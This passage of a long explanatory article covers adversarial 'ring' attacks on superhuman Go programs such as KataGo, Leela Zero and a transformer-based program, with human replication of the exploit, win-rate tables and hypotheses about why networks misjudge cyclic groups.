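The second adversary was trained against the patched program and took far more compute than the first, about 2,223 V100 days, or 14 per cent of the minimum estimate for KataGo. Most of that compute was used to run the victim's search, since the adversary played only about a million games, less than 2 per cent of KataGo's total. A version saved at 7.6 per cent of KataGo's compute already won 94 per cent of its games against the victim at 4,096 visits.

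The adversary played differently earlier in training, before it learned to use the ring. A strong Go player on the team studied games from successive stages and found no consistent plan in the earliest ones, where KataGo misjudged liberties in various positions. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was giving up most of the board so that KataGo would build one enormous group with few liberties. It surrounded this group with ko fights and single stones in atari. KataGo often exposed the group to capture by filling one of its last two liberties to connect it to another group.

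This worked well against victims that didn't search, but almost never against those using 4,096 visits. The adversary turned mainly to rings after about 270 million training steps, but it still struggled against victims that searched until nearly 500 million, probably because the capture came so soon after the victim's decisive mistake that a modest search could find it. Towards the end of training, it learned to set traps with more moves between the mistake and the capture.

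The ring seems essential to the final strategy. The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19 but won only on boards of at least 12 by 12, the same sizes on which it built rings.

One of the earliest KataGo networks in the curriculum, much smaller and weaker than the final one, resisted some of these attacks better than later networks did. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the threatened group. The team's expert does not think the network detected the danger. The stronger networks had learned not to waste moves on groups they rated as safe, which is normally a large part of playing well.

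### One game from the lure to the capture

In a game that Wang and colleagues describe in detail, KataGo, with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move, plays Black against the adversary. The adversary opens poorly, and before move 10 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 90 per cent. A strong human playing Black would be just as confident of winning.

At move 20, White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board, in an area where it looks certain to die. Elsewhere White plays mostly on the second and third lines, close to the edge, and leaves the centre to Black. This feeble-looking play may serve a purpose, because Black becomes so strong in the centre that KataGo later leaves several of White's moves there unanswered.

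Black surrounds the square group, as a good player would. From move 74, White uses the apparently dead stones as the inner side of a trap and begins to build an outer wall. Building it takes more than a hundred moves. Black's surrounding stones gradually join into a ring in the top left, with White's stones both inside it and around it.

As late as move 189, Black could save the ring with one straightforward move and win the game by a huge margin. The team's expert thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find that move. KataGo plays somewhere else, and after that nothing can save the ring. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black never recovers the points.

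White captures the stones and removes them from the board, so White would win under any version of the Go rules. A commenter in the LessWrong thread who looked at one of the new games called KataGo's mistake a very serious blunder and thought it answered the complaint about scoring technicalities.

The plan is regular enough that a member of the team later learned to play it by hand. Wu suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once, which would make the group look much safer than it is.

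The adversary relies heavily on this one plan, even in games it loses. In each of ten lost games that the expert examined, it had set up a ring or come within one stone of one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but didn't. In the other six, KataGo escaped by capturing some of the surrounding stones or by connecting the ring to another group. KataGo may not have detected a threat in those six games, since most of the moves that saved it were also sensible ways to finish a game it was winning.

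### Win rates and the effect of search

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches. The table gives its win rates, with the number of games in brackets.

| KataGo's visits per move | Without the passing patch | With the passing patch |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% (1,000) | 100% (1,048) |
| 4,096 | 97.3% (1,000) | 95.7% (1,052) |
| 1 million | 82% (50) | – |
| 10 million | 72% (50) | – |

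The attack works at least as well without the patch, so it does not exploit anything the patch introduced. The estimates in the bottom two rows are imprecise because each is based on only 50 games. Their 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 69 to 91 per cent and about 58 to 84 per cent, so the difference between them could easily be chance, but the fall from 97 to 82 per cent is too large to attribute to chance. In the games at ten million visits, KataGo also ran 1,024 lines of search in parallel, which tends to make play somewhat weaker than running the same number of visits one after another.

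Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, used about a hundredth as much search when it played professionals. More search makes KataGo harder to beat, but no practical amount made it safe from attack.

These figures are for KataGo as it was in 2022. The adversary also won all 50 games against a larger network released in December of that year, which played with 200 visits. KataGo's training then began to include ring positions. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues had to train a new ring-making adversary, but it still won 56 per cent of games against a network from May 2024 that played with 65,536 visits.

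If KataGo wins more often with extra search, it may understand a ring better or merely be less likely to form one. To distinguish these explanations, the team's expert took ten games that KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. In each he found the last position from which KataGo could still have won, and gave the program more visits there. It chose a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000, and in eight with 500,000.

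The final adversary had trained against much more search, and KataGo had to look further ahead to detect its attacks. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 games against less search. Each extra move multiplies the number of continuations the search has to consider. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits on each, but it still chose a losing move every time. These positions are harder than average because they come only from games that KataGo lost despite a large search, but they show how far the network can misdirect the search.

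### A weak player that gains nothing from thinking longer

Against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own. Searching more than that did not help and may have made it slightly worse. Stronger Go programs normally gain from more search, so this suggests that the adversary does not win by calculating further than its victim.

The result may also be flat because the adversary's search assumes that KataGo will reply without searching, and searching deeper under a wrong assumption may not help much. Some of its defeats fit this explanation. It lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, and in five of those it squandered a winning position. When the researchers replayed the five positions with the exact search, the adversary found the right move in all of them. It needed only 10 simulated visits for each of KataGo's replies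 in two of the positions, and 100,000 in one. An attacker with a better model of KataGo's search would probably have won more than 82 per cent of its games.

Whatever the full explanation, the results form the cycle that Wang and colleagues were looking for: the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo at these settings is far stronger than any novice, and the novice on the research team beat the adversary.

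### Was the victim really superhuman?

Nobody arranged a match between this KataGo network and the best professionals. The chain of matches behind its estimated ratings begins with ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30 while using 80,000 visits per move. From there, Wang and colleagues reason as follows:

1. They assume that this version of ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points and, with the top human at 3845, a rating of at least 4245.
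2. A later version of ELF OpenGo was about 150 points stronger, which makes 4395.
3. The best network from KataGo's first published training run was slightly stronger than that version when each had 1,600 visits. They assume that it would also be at least as strong at 80,000, and give it 4395 too.
4. The same early network is about 834 points weaker with 1,600 visits than with 80,000, judging by how KataGo's strength grows with search.
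5. The 2022 network, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early one at 1,600 visits. That puts it a further 823 points down, at about 2738, the level of a weak professional.
6. Matches between KataGo networks show how much search adds. With 8 visits the 2022 network reaches about 3063, within the world's top 500, and with 512 it reaches about 4500.

The first link is the most doubtful, because a program with a true win rate below 90 per cent could also win 20 games in a row. At 95 per cent confidence, 20 straight wins support only a rate of at least about 83 per cent. Using 83 per cent instead of 90 lowers every rating in the chain by roughly 120 points. KataGo with 512 visits would still be rated more than 500 points above the best human, and the main attack results are for 4,096 visits or more. Only large errors elsewhere in the chain, all in the same direction, would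 change the conclusion.

The lower end of the scale has some independent support. A slightly weaker KataGo network had played without search on KGS, a public Go server, and its rank there matched those of players in the European top 100. This roughly agrees with the chain's estimate of a weak professional. Online ranks are not very reliable, though, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. People play less seriously online than in tournaments, some cheat with Go programs, and anyone can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its habits.

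### An earlier attack on a copy of AlphaZero

At least one other program of KataGo's type has also lost to a trained opponent. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) presents a general method for estimating an agent's exploitability. An earlier method for poker relied on rules of thumb specific to that game. The new method replaces them with deep reinforcement learning combined with search, so it can work in different games. Like the KataGo attack, the method trains an opponent against a fixed agent and uses that agent's own policy to predict its replies.

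In Go, they attacked a private copy of AlphaZero. According to Wang and colleagues, the trained opponent won 90 per cent of its games when AlphaZero played without search and 65 per cent when it searched with 800 visits. The two groups worked at about the same time and attacked programs with unrelated code. Wang and colleagues take the shared vulnerability as confirmation that the cause is AlphaZero-style training and not a bug in KataGo.

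Both KataGo and AlphaZero seem exploitable, but we don't know whether they share the same weakness. Wang and colleagues list their study of how their adversary plays as one of their additions to the earlier work on AlphaZero. On their own, the win rates against AlphaZero could reflect rings, early passes or something else. They also don't show whether that adversary was a poor player with one good trick. Amateurs have beaten Wang and colleagues' own adversary, but Wang and colleagues cite no such games against the one that beat AlphaZero.

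The victim's strength is also uncertain. It had never played KataGo or a human, and because it is private, Wang and colleagues could not arrange a match. They estimated its strength at 800 visits from its results against other programs, but the estimate depended heavily on which program they used. A comparison through GNU Go, an old and fairly weak program, put it at about 3174 Elo, around 300th in the world. Two comparisons through a stronger program, Pachi, gave 3419 and 3813. A longer route through earlier versions of AlphaGo placed it slightly above Lee Sedol. The victim was clearly a very strong player, but it is unclear whether it was superhuman, and Timbers and colleagues did not test it with more than 800 visits.

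## Wins by people, transfer to other programs, and weaknesses found in ordinary use

The trained adversary could query KataGo's own network before every move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the Go expert on the research team, beat KataGo with no help from a computer during play. He studied records of the adversary's games until he understood its plan, then followed the plan himself.

Pelrine's best-documented results come from the KGS server, where he played under the same conditions as anyone else. He faced JBXKata005, a 9-dan bot that ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection with the team. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time. Wang and colleagues report that Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the game he lost, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website, he captured the ring but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games give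 only a rough win rate, and at 95 per cent confidence the true figure could be as low as 68 per cent, which is still far more than an amateur could expect from playing normal Go.

Pelrine followed the adversary's plan. He lured the program into forming a ring, then surrounded and captured the ring. The table lists the move numbers of the diagrams that show each stage in four of his wins.

| Opponent | Inner group set up | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
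|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | 36 | 122 | 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | 61 | 156 | 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | 41 | 133 | 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine handicap stones | 38 | 141 | 227 |

Completing the ring is not always a mistake. In the game against KataGo, Pelrine had arranged the stones so that by move 95 completing it was the right move. KataGo's mistake came later, when it failed to rescue the ring. In the even game against JBXKata005, the ring still had several liberties at move 189 but could no longer be saved. The bot played on for dozens of moves before resigning.

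Pelrine's wins at 100,000 visits, a strongly superhuman setting, rule out limited search as the explanation. The KataGo network he beat at that setting was one David Wu had trained for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as the one their adversary had attacked. Pelrine used the same plan to beat Leela Zero, an open-source program by other developers, at 100,000 visits. He also won six of nine games against it at 4,096 visits.

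### Giving the program nine stones

Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine stones. A teacher might give a beginner a nine-stone handicap. Black then has nine stones on the board when White first moves, instead of the usual one, which amounts to eight free moves. The stones go on marked points in the corners, along the sides and in the centre, so they support Black wherever a fight breaks out.

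The handicap made the first step harder, because Black's stones surrounded the inner group from the start. Pelrine's wall around the ring was also full of defects. At move 141 the bot could easily have saved its group by living inside the wall or capturing key stones. It did neither, because it failed to recognise this one threat, and losing the group cancelled its huge head start.

### Why it matters that a person could do it

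Pelrine's wins make it very unlikely that the adversary beat KataGo through an exact arrangement of stones that happened to upset one network. He faced different positions in every game, and he could not look up how the network would respond. Attacks on neural networks can depend on tiny details that mean nothing to a person, as when an image classifier fails after changes to a picture that nobody would notice.

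A commenter in a second LessWrong discussion, in which Wu also took part, explains why a person's success is informative. Nobody can memorise a dense tree of winning moves, so the player has to compress it into an idea that applies to many positions, which Go players would call a strategy. The commenter says the adversary could instead have won by making reasonable-looking moves that KataGo answered badly, without anyone being able to identify a coherent plan behind the win.

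Another participant objected that it was misleading to say people had beaten the strongest programs, because a large training run had found the plan for them. The reply was that chess players also prepare with computers and still have to learn the ideas and apply them at the board. The dispute is mostly over who deserves the credit. The plan works across many positions no matter who found it, and a person can describe the kind of position where the program fails.

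Pelrine didn't need the target's weights, its move probabilities, or many practice games against it. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore learn an attack on an open-source program and use it on one whose workings are secret.

### Does the weakness extend beyond KataGo?

Wang and colleagues also played their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. Leela Zero, searching up to 40,000 visits per move, lost 8 of 132 games, or 6.1 per cent. ELF OpenGo, with 80,000, lost 5 of 142, or 3.5 per cent. With samples this small, the difference between the two rates could easily be chance. Both programs were playing at full strength, and at these settings each won most of its games against KataGo at 128 visits.

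These rates are low compared with the 97 per cent against KataGo, but they are far too high for a player of the adversary's general ability. By the Elo formula, someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the best human would be rated about 575 points lower, at around 3270. That is the level of a strong professional, whereas the adversary ranks as a novice on KGS.

The rates were low partly because the adversary's search still predicted KataGo's replies, which often differed from its opponents' actual moves. The plan also depends on the victim playing in certain places, so a version tuned to how one program plays can easily fail against another, as often happened even between versions of KataGo.

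Wu tested whether other programs misjudge cyclic groups, separately from whether an adversary can steer a game towards them. He gave positions containing these groups to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero, and examined the outputs of their policy and value heads. He reports that all three misjudged the positions massively, as KataGo did. Wu thinks the adversary had low win rates against other programs mainly because it had trained only against KataGo, though he allows that some programs may happen to prefer moves that make cyclic groups harder to form. He expects that an adversary trained against those programs would win consistently.

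Pelrine's games support this reading. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, whereas the trained adversary won about one in sixteen at up to 40,000. The difference in visits explains some of the gap, but Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. A person who understands the aim of the plan can adjust it when the opponent makes an unexpected move, and the adversary was bad at this.

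Wang and colleagues list other people who have independently used the attack to beat KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt (a strong Chinese program) and Sai. In the second LessWrong discussion, a member of their team said that someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili appeared to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

These reports show that the attack can work on each of those programs. We can't use them to estimate how often it works, because people tend to publish their wins and not their failed attempts. Even Pelrine's record gives usable rates only for his 15 even games against one bot and his nine games against Leela Zero.

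The reports also can't show whether the training or the type of network caused the losses, because KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo share both. All four learned by self-play and use convolutional networks, in which each point on the board exchanges information only with nearby points at each layer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a program that differs in only one of the two, such as one built on a transformer. Wu wrote in the discussion that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

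### Weaknesses that needed no trained attacker

Before anyone trained an adversary, people had found other faults in Go programs, mostly by using them. The best known involves *ladders*, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, the defender has only one move that extends a threatened group, and the attacker has only one that renews the threat. Each exchange repeats the situation one space further along the diagonal. The defender loses the group if the ladder runs into the edge of the board or the attacker's stones. If it reaches other stones of the defender's, the group escapes and the attacker's position is usually badly damaged.

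Ladders are awkward for a program because the outcome may be dozens of moves away and depend on a stone at the far side of the board, whereas a person can follow the diagonal with a finger and see where it ends. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* that ELF OpenGo often mishandled ladders. Wang and colleagues, whose survey of known faults draws largely on discussions with David Wu, report that many programs had the same trouble, mainly early in training and with little search, but sometimes even with thousands of visits per move.

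KataGo's developers solved the problem by writing a separate routine that works out ladders and passes the result to the network as part of its input. Programs also occasionally missed that an opponent could capture a very large group within a move or two, in situations that an intermediate player would judge correctly. To address this, the developers gave KataGo's network liberty counts calculated by ordinary code, but KataGo still misjudges rings despite these inputs.

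Another known weakness involves the "flying dagger" of the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. This opening is an extremely complicated *joseki*, a standard sequence of moves in a corner. Some variations contain unusual moves that a player must find to avoid falling behind. KataGo's developers added a large collection of these variations to its training. As of 2023, other programs still played some of them badly.

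Mirror Go, in which one player copies the other's moves across a diagonal, has been less of a problem. Programs usually have no specific answer to it, but it wins only if none of their normal good moves happens to break the symmetry, which is unlikely over a long game.

People have also built positions by hand to find faults. Wang and colleagues describe one in which several separate black groups stand in columns beside a large white group. Black can always win by following a simple rule. If White plays between two black groups, Black connects them at once, and otherwise Black connects any pair. Once all the groups are connected, they surround and capture the white stones. When KataGo played against itself from this position, it lost 40 per cent of the time as Black, perhaps because a single mistake in the long sequence loses the game. The position is very unlikely to arise in a real game,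 but a similar one gave the team the idea for the project.

Programs that specialise in life-and-death problems also struggle with unusual positions. Shih and colleagues found that one such solver, whose AlphaZero-like network had trained on nearly 3,000 of these problems, misjudged rare patterns. In one problem with two correct first moves, its value estimates were inaccurate for the first two moves of both solutions and became accurate only after the third. The network was very small, so this is weak evidence about KataGo, but it shows that training on life-and-death problems doesn't by itself eliminate errors on rare ones.

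The cyclic attack combines three features that most of these faults don't: it works on top programs even when they search a great deal, it reliably wins the game, and it doesn't depend on an exact sequence or position. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Ordinary use is good at revealing faults in ladders and openings because those come up all the time. Developers can then write a routine or add examples to fix a fault, but only once they know what is wrong.

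### What it takes to beat KataGo by playing well

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in a three-game series in Seoul. He chose to play with a two-stone handicap, which amounts to one free move and is worth roughly 18 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son reports Shin's view that humans cannot beat such a program in an even game, but that he would be the favourite with three stones. The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

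Few people expected Shin Jin-seo to win the series. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength to KataGo in practice, even with a two-stone handicap. *신공지능*, a column in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, adds that few professionals had held out against KataGo in practice games even with three stones. Some analysts had thought a human might need six.

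Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's second move was unfamiliar, and he thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless, and he resigned after 245 moves. A strange and slightly inferior move can evidently unsettle a great human player too. Unlike a frozen network, though, Shin could adapt, and he came back two days later with a new approach.

In the second game he steered into an opening sequence of more than 50 moves that settled about a quarter of the board. Yangcheng Evening News calls it the flying dagger, though International Business Times calls it the "AlphaGo joseki". He wanted to shrink the area where KataGo could catch up, not to exploit the old weakness, and he held on to win by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5. The Korea Times quotes him as saying that he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with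 two stones. He also said that the program takes no desperate risks even when it is behind, which suits an opponent protecting a lead.

After months of study, the best player in the world needed one free move to win narrowly, while an amateur who knew about rings could give a KataGo bot eight free moves and still beat it. The two cases involve different networks several years apart, and KataGo's training had included ring positions since December 2022, so comparing them can't give a precise size for the weakness. But the difference is far too large to be explained by Pelrine being better at Go than people supposed.

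Ke Jie, another leading professional, who lost all three of his games against AlphaGo in 2017, has since drawn attention to the trick in a livestream. He said that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing dumb, even when they give the program a nine-stone head start, and that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the flaw at the time. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a user's post of 20 August on the Chinese news portal iFeng, reports his remarks.

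The post is a remark rather than a test, since it describes no games and names no network or settings. Ke referred to research that used weak programs to beat strong ones, so he was probably repeating an existing result. His description of the method, making chaotic moves until the program wears itself out, also omits the most important part. Crude strategies such as random moves near the edge sometimes beat the 2022 KataGo network when it played without search, but they no longer worked well once it searched even four positions per move.

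## What the network gets wrong about ring-shaped groups

In the games it lost to the ring-making adversary, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate then collapsed, often only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Wang and colleagues scored these estimates against the final results using binary cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.69 whether the program wins or loses, while a 99 per cent forecast of a win scores 4.6 if the program loses.

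With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo's average score in the games it lost was worse than in ordinary self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end. This is compatible with a collapse just before the ring was captured, because play can continue long afterward.

KataGo has a winning position until its last chance to save the ring passes, so until then its prediction of a win is wrong only as a forecast of its own play. The clearest misjudgement comes in the few moves between that last chance and the capture, when no defence works and KataGo still predicts a win.

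KataGo's estimate of its chances sometimes swings before it settles. In one randomly chosen game, it jumped several times between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident. Its network is convolutional, like KataGo's, but far smaller, so a small convolutional network can learn to forecast such games when its training is full of rings. But the adversary only had to learn how games against KataGo end, which is easier than judging a ring correctly. Wang and colleagues suspect that the adversary sometimes misjudges rings too.

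### Breaking the ring removes the error

The positions KataGo misjudged contained a very large group with enemy stones trapped inside it and more enemy stones around it. Any of these unusual features might have caused the error, so David Wu edited positions to separate their effects. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared.

Wu broke the ring with a *crosscut*, a two-by-two block of points in which each colour occupies one diagonal, so neither colour connects through it. If Black's ring surrounds a white group, a crosscut breaks Black's chain of stones, but the white stones inside still can't join those outside. Wu found that KataGo had no trouble with positions like this, although it consistently misjudged similar ones in which the ring was complete. It made no difference whether most of the surrounding group's liberties lay outside it or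 between it and the inner group.

If KataGo had a general problem with surrounded groups, or with liberties in enclosed spaces, these edits would not have fixed it. One sceptic argued that the ring could not fully explain the errors because KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems with interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since those problems contain no large ring.

Wang and colleagues made even smaller edits. In a position they built by hand, swapping the colours of two adjacent stones completed or broke the ring. The swap did not change the score, the best next moves, any group's liberties or whether any group was alive or dead. In a position from a game that one of them had played against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone completed or broke the ring and altered the score by at most one point. In both positions the ring was already dead, whether complete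 or broken, yet many versions of the KataGo network gave very different evaluations depending on whether it was complete.

KataGo has also misjudged a ring with one stone missing. Wang and colleagues think the network probably treats such a shape as a ring. This need not conflict with Wu's result. A crosscut actually breaks the ring, but a player can often fill an empty gap in time, so the stones on either side may be effectively connected.

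### Counting the same liberty several times

Wu's explanation starts with how information spreads in a convolutional network. Each layer passes information only between neighbouring points, so information from the far end of a group takes many layers to arrive. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. KataGo also uses *global pooling*, which shares summary values across the whole board, but these values don't show which stones connect to which.

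Wu thinks that under these constraints, training could easily settle on a simple way of counting liberties. At each stone, the network would keep a separate running total for each direction along the group. If the total from the east is 3 and the stone touches one empty point, the network would pass a total of 4 to the west. Enemy stones would block the totals in both directions.

A simplified model shows why this works on a chain and fails on a ring. Number the stones of a group in order and let $\ell_i$ be the number of liberties next to stone $i$, assuming that each liberty touches only one stone of the group. The total travelling in one direction, as it stands at stone $i$ after $t$ layers, is

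$$m_i^{(t)} = \ell_i + m_{i-1}^{(t-1)}, \qquad m_i^{(0)} = 0$$

In a chain, the first stone has nothing before it, so the total stops growing once it includes every stone up to $i$. A ring has no first stone, so the total continues around the ring and counts the same liberties a second time.

The table uses an example of 12 stones with 3 liberties between them. Twelve is the fewest stones that can form a closed ring around a two-by-two block of enemy stones. The table gives the total after each number of layers, read at the last stone of a chain and at any stone of a ring.

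| Layers | Chain of 12 stones | Ring of 12 stones |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 3 | 6 |
| 36 | 3 | 9 |

These numbers come from the model, and nobody has measured them inside KataGo, but an error this large could be serious. A group with 3 liberties loses a capturing race against a group with 5, while a group with 9 would win easily and could safely ignore the threat for several moves. A program that counted 9 liberties for a group with only 3 would therefore have good reason to play elsewhere.

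Double counting could begin before a total has gone all the way round the ring. To find a chain's liberties, the network has to add the totals from both directions, because each covers only the stones on one side. In a ring, both totals eventually cover the same stones. With 12 stones, the overlap begins at the seventh layer.

To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring a total had already passed through. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn, partly because each layer has its own weights and has to learn its step separately. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can take in the whole shape and the shape is extremely common in ordinary games.

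Large rings that aren't already safe are much rarer. Wu estimates that they appear in fewer than one game in a thousand. He says a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional tournaments and leagues, and it usually makes the news in the Go world. A simple method works in more than 99.9 per cent of games, so learning a better one would improve the network's results very little during training.

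Even so, KataGo may have met thousands of such rings in training. It had played more than 50 million games, and if only one in 10,000 contained a dangerous ring, that would be over 5,000 games. But self-play may have taught the network that these rings were safe. When both players wrongly believe that a ring is safe, neither has much reason to attack or defend it. The ring often survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm their belief.

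Wu also has more direct evidence that lack of practice mattered. After KataGo's training started including a small share of games that began from ring positions, the network's evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months.

In early 2023 Wu was more than 70 per cent confident in this general account. He thought the details might be wrong, but that the combination of a convolutional network and scarce examples would still be the main reason for the failure.

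The simplest version of the hypothesis is hard to reconcile with KataGo's input, which includes liberty counts, so the network does not need to add up liberties itself. In Wang and colleagues' edited positions, those counts were the same whether or not the ring was complete, but the network's evaluation changed.

A broader version fits the known inputs better. The outcome of a capturing race depends on how many moves the opponent needs to complete the capture, which can be more than the number of liberties. For instance, the opponent may have to protect one of its own stones before it can safely fill the next liberty. The outcome also depends on eyes. The network has to compute both the moves and the eyes itself, and it could count them more than once around a ring. Counting an eye twice would be especially harmful, because the network would then treat a ring with one eye as permanently alive.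 No experiment has shown that KataGo makes this particular mistake.

### A difference at layer 26

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on positions with complete and broken rings. Each main layer of the 2022 network has 256 *channels*, which are 19 by 19 grids with one number for each point on the board. The researchers used no search, so any difference came from the network alone.

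They first compared nine successive versions of the network on a ring from a real game. Only the two newest had trained on ring positions. All nine behaved similarly up to about layer 11. After that the newest began to differ from the rest, and from about layer 21 the two retrained versions differed greatly from the others. At layer 26, two or three channels in the newest version differed from those in the 2022 network across the entire board.

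Next they kept the 2022 network fixed and compared its activations on a ring with those on a broken version of the ring, in both the real game and the hand-built position. The same channels stood out. Retraining had therefore changed the network's activations in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

In another pair of positions, the ring was alive, and the researchers moved one stone by a single point, which opened the ring without affecting its safety. The two main channels still stood out, though less strongly. As a control, the researchers took a shape that was already broken and moved a stone that had no bearing on it. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they do not react to every small change on the board.

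These comparisons show where the network's activations differ, but not how the network reaches its verdict. The retrained versions had already diverged from the older ones before layer 26, and Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the root cause. The channels may only be where an earlier error shows up most strongly.

A difference across the whole board might also reflect the network's estimate of who is winning, since any channel that carries this estimate will change when the estimate does. The position with the living ring counts somewhat against this reading, because the same player was winning whether or not the ring was complete, and the channels still differed. But the network's confidence in the result may have changed when the ring opened, which could explain the weaker difference.

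The comparisons also don't test the counting hypothesis directly. A direct test would require finding running totals in the activations and checking whether they keep growing around a ring but level off along a chain. Testing cause and effect would also require changing the activations, for example by *activation patching*, which copies values that a network computed for one input into its processing of another. If copying the two main channels from a broken ring into a complete one corrected KataGo's evaluation, that would be good evidence that they contribute to the error, whereas if it made no difference, they would look more like a side effect.

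### A Go program without convolutions

If the trouble comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a network that can compare distant points directly might avoid it. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues tested this with a Go program built around a *vision transformer*. Such a network divides its input into patches and uses an operation called attention to combine information from any of them, however far apart. Their program padded the board to 20 by 20 points and split it into 100 patches of two by two, so information could cross the whole board in a single layer.

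The final network had 16 layers. It learned from games played by transformers, not from KataGo's games, and its training took 563 V100 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues estimated its Elo rating at 3974 when it used 65,536 visits per move, slightly above the highest rating any human had reached. That estimate is uncertain, but the program also won two of three games against professionals, so it was strong enough for a fair test.

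The transformer had the same weakness. With 65,536 visits, it lost 78 per cent of its games to a version of the ring-making adversary that had trained further against it. That extra training took 409 V100 days, nearly three-quarters of the compute used to train the transformer. The original adversary, trained only against KataGo, still won 2.5 per cent of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and he found this the easiest of the newer attacks to carry out.

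For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch with similar settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the new adversary, so the attack did not rely on anything specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original adversary as their general play improved. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, so the transformer may be slightly more resistant at a given strength.

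The error also appears on a small board. Tseng and colleagues built an 11-by-11 position in which Black was winning and had the transformer estimate White's chance of winning.

| Position | Visits | White's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ring | 512 | 79.9% |
| One stone swapped, breaking the ring | 512 | 1.7% |
| Complete ring | 2,048 | 6.5% |

The first two estimates are averages over ten trials. As with KataGo, breaking the ring removed the mistake, although in this position a modest increase in search also removed it.

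Tseng and colleagues conclude that adding a few layers to the transformer would probably not solve the problem, though a much deeper transformer or a different design might. Its sixteen layers might be too few to follow a long ring, even though information can cross the board in one step. If so, the transformer should do better on a smaller board, where rings are shorter. But the adversary could still beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13, compared with 12 by 12 for KataGo's 2022 network.

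The experiment undermines the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolution, because it shows that a network without convolutions can also misjudge rings. Wu had made no prediction about transformers, and KataGo might still count liberties twice in the way he described. A transformer could even learn a similar method, since attention can pass information from neighbour to neighbour, though it doesn't have to. But the limits of convolution can no longer explain why so many different programs share the weakness.

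The other part of his explanation still holds, that a network can learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly every ordinary game and gets too little practice with dangerous rings to learn anything better. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the common cause is self-play or, more broadly, deep learning itself. Testing their transformer can't distinguish between the two, because it also learned by self-play. It used KataGo's input features and output layers too, so the experiment changed only the middle of the network.

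A hybrid network with convolutional and transformer layers learned from recorded games instead of self-play. On a set of ring positions, it was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. This suggests that a network can acquire the weakness without self-play. But recorded games would contain few dangerous rings too, so the weakness could still come from having too few examples to learn from.

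Network design can still affect how hard a long pattern is to learn. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a test using ladders. The researchers froze trained networks and added a small output to each, which learned to recognise ladders from the network's activations using about 1.66 million examples from online games. This output could succeed only if the activations contained information about ladders. It worked significantly better on a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers than on a purely convolutional one. Convolution may therefore also make rings harder to judge, although replacing it does not solve the problem.

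### The algorithm is still unknown

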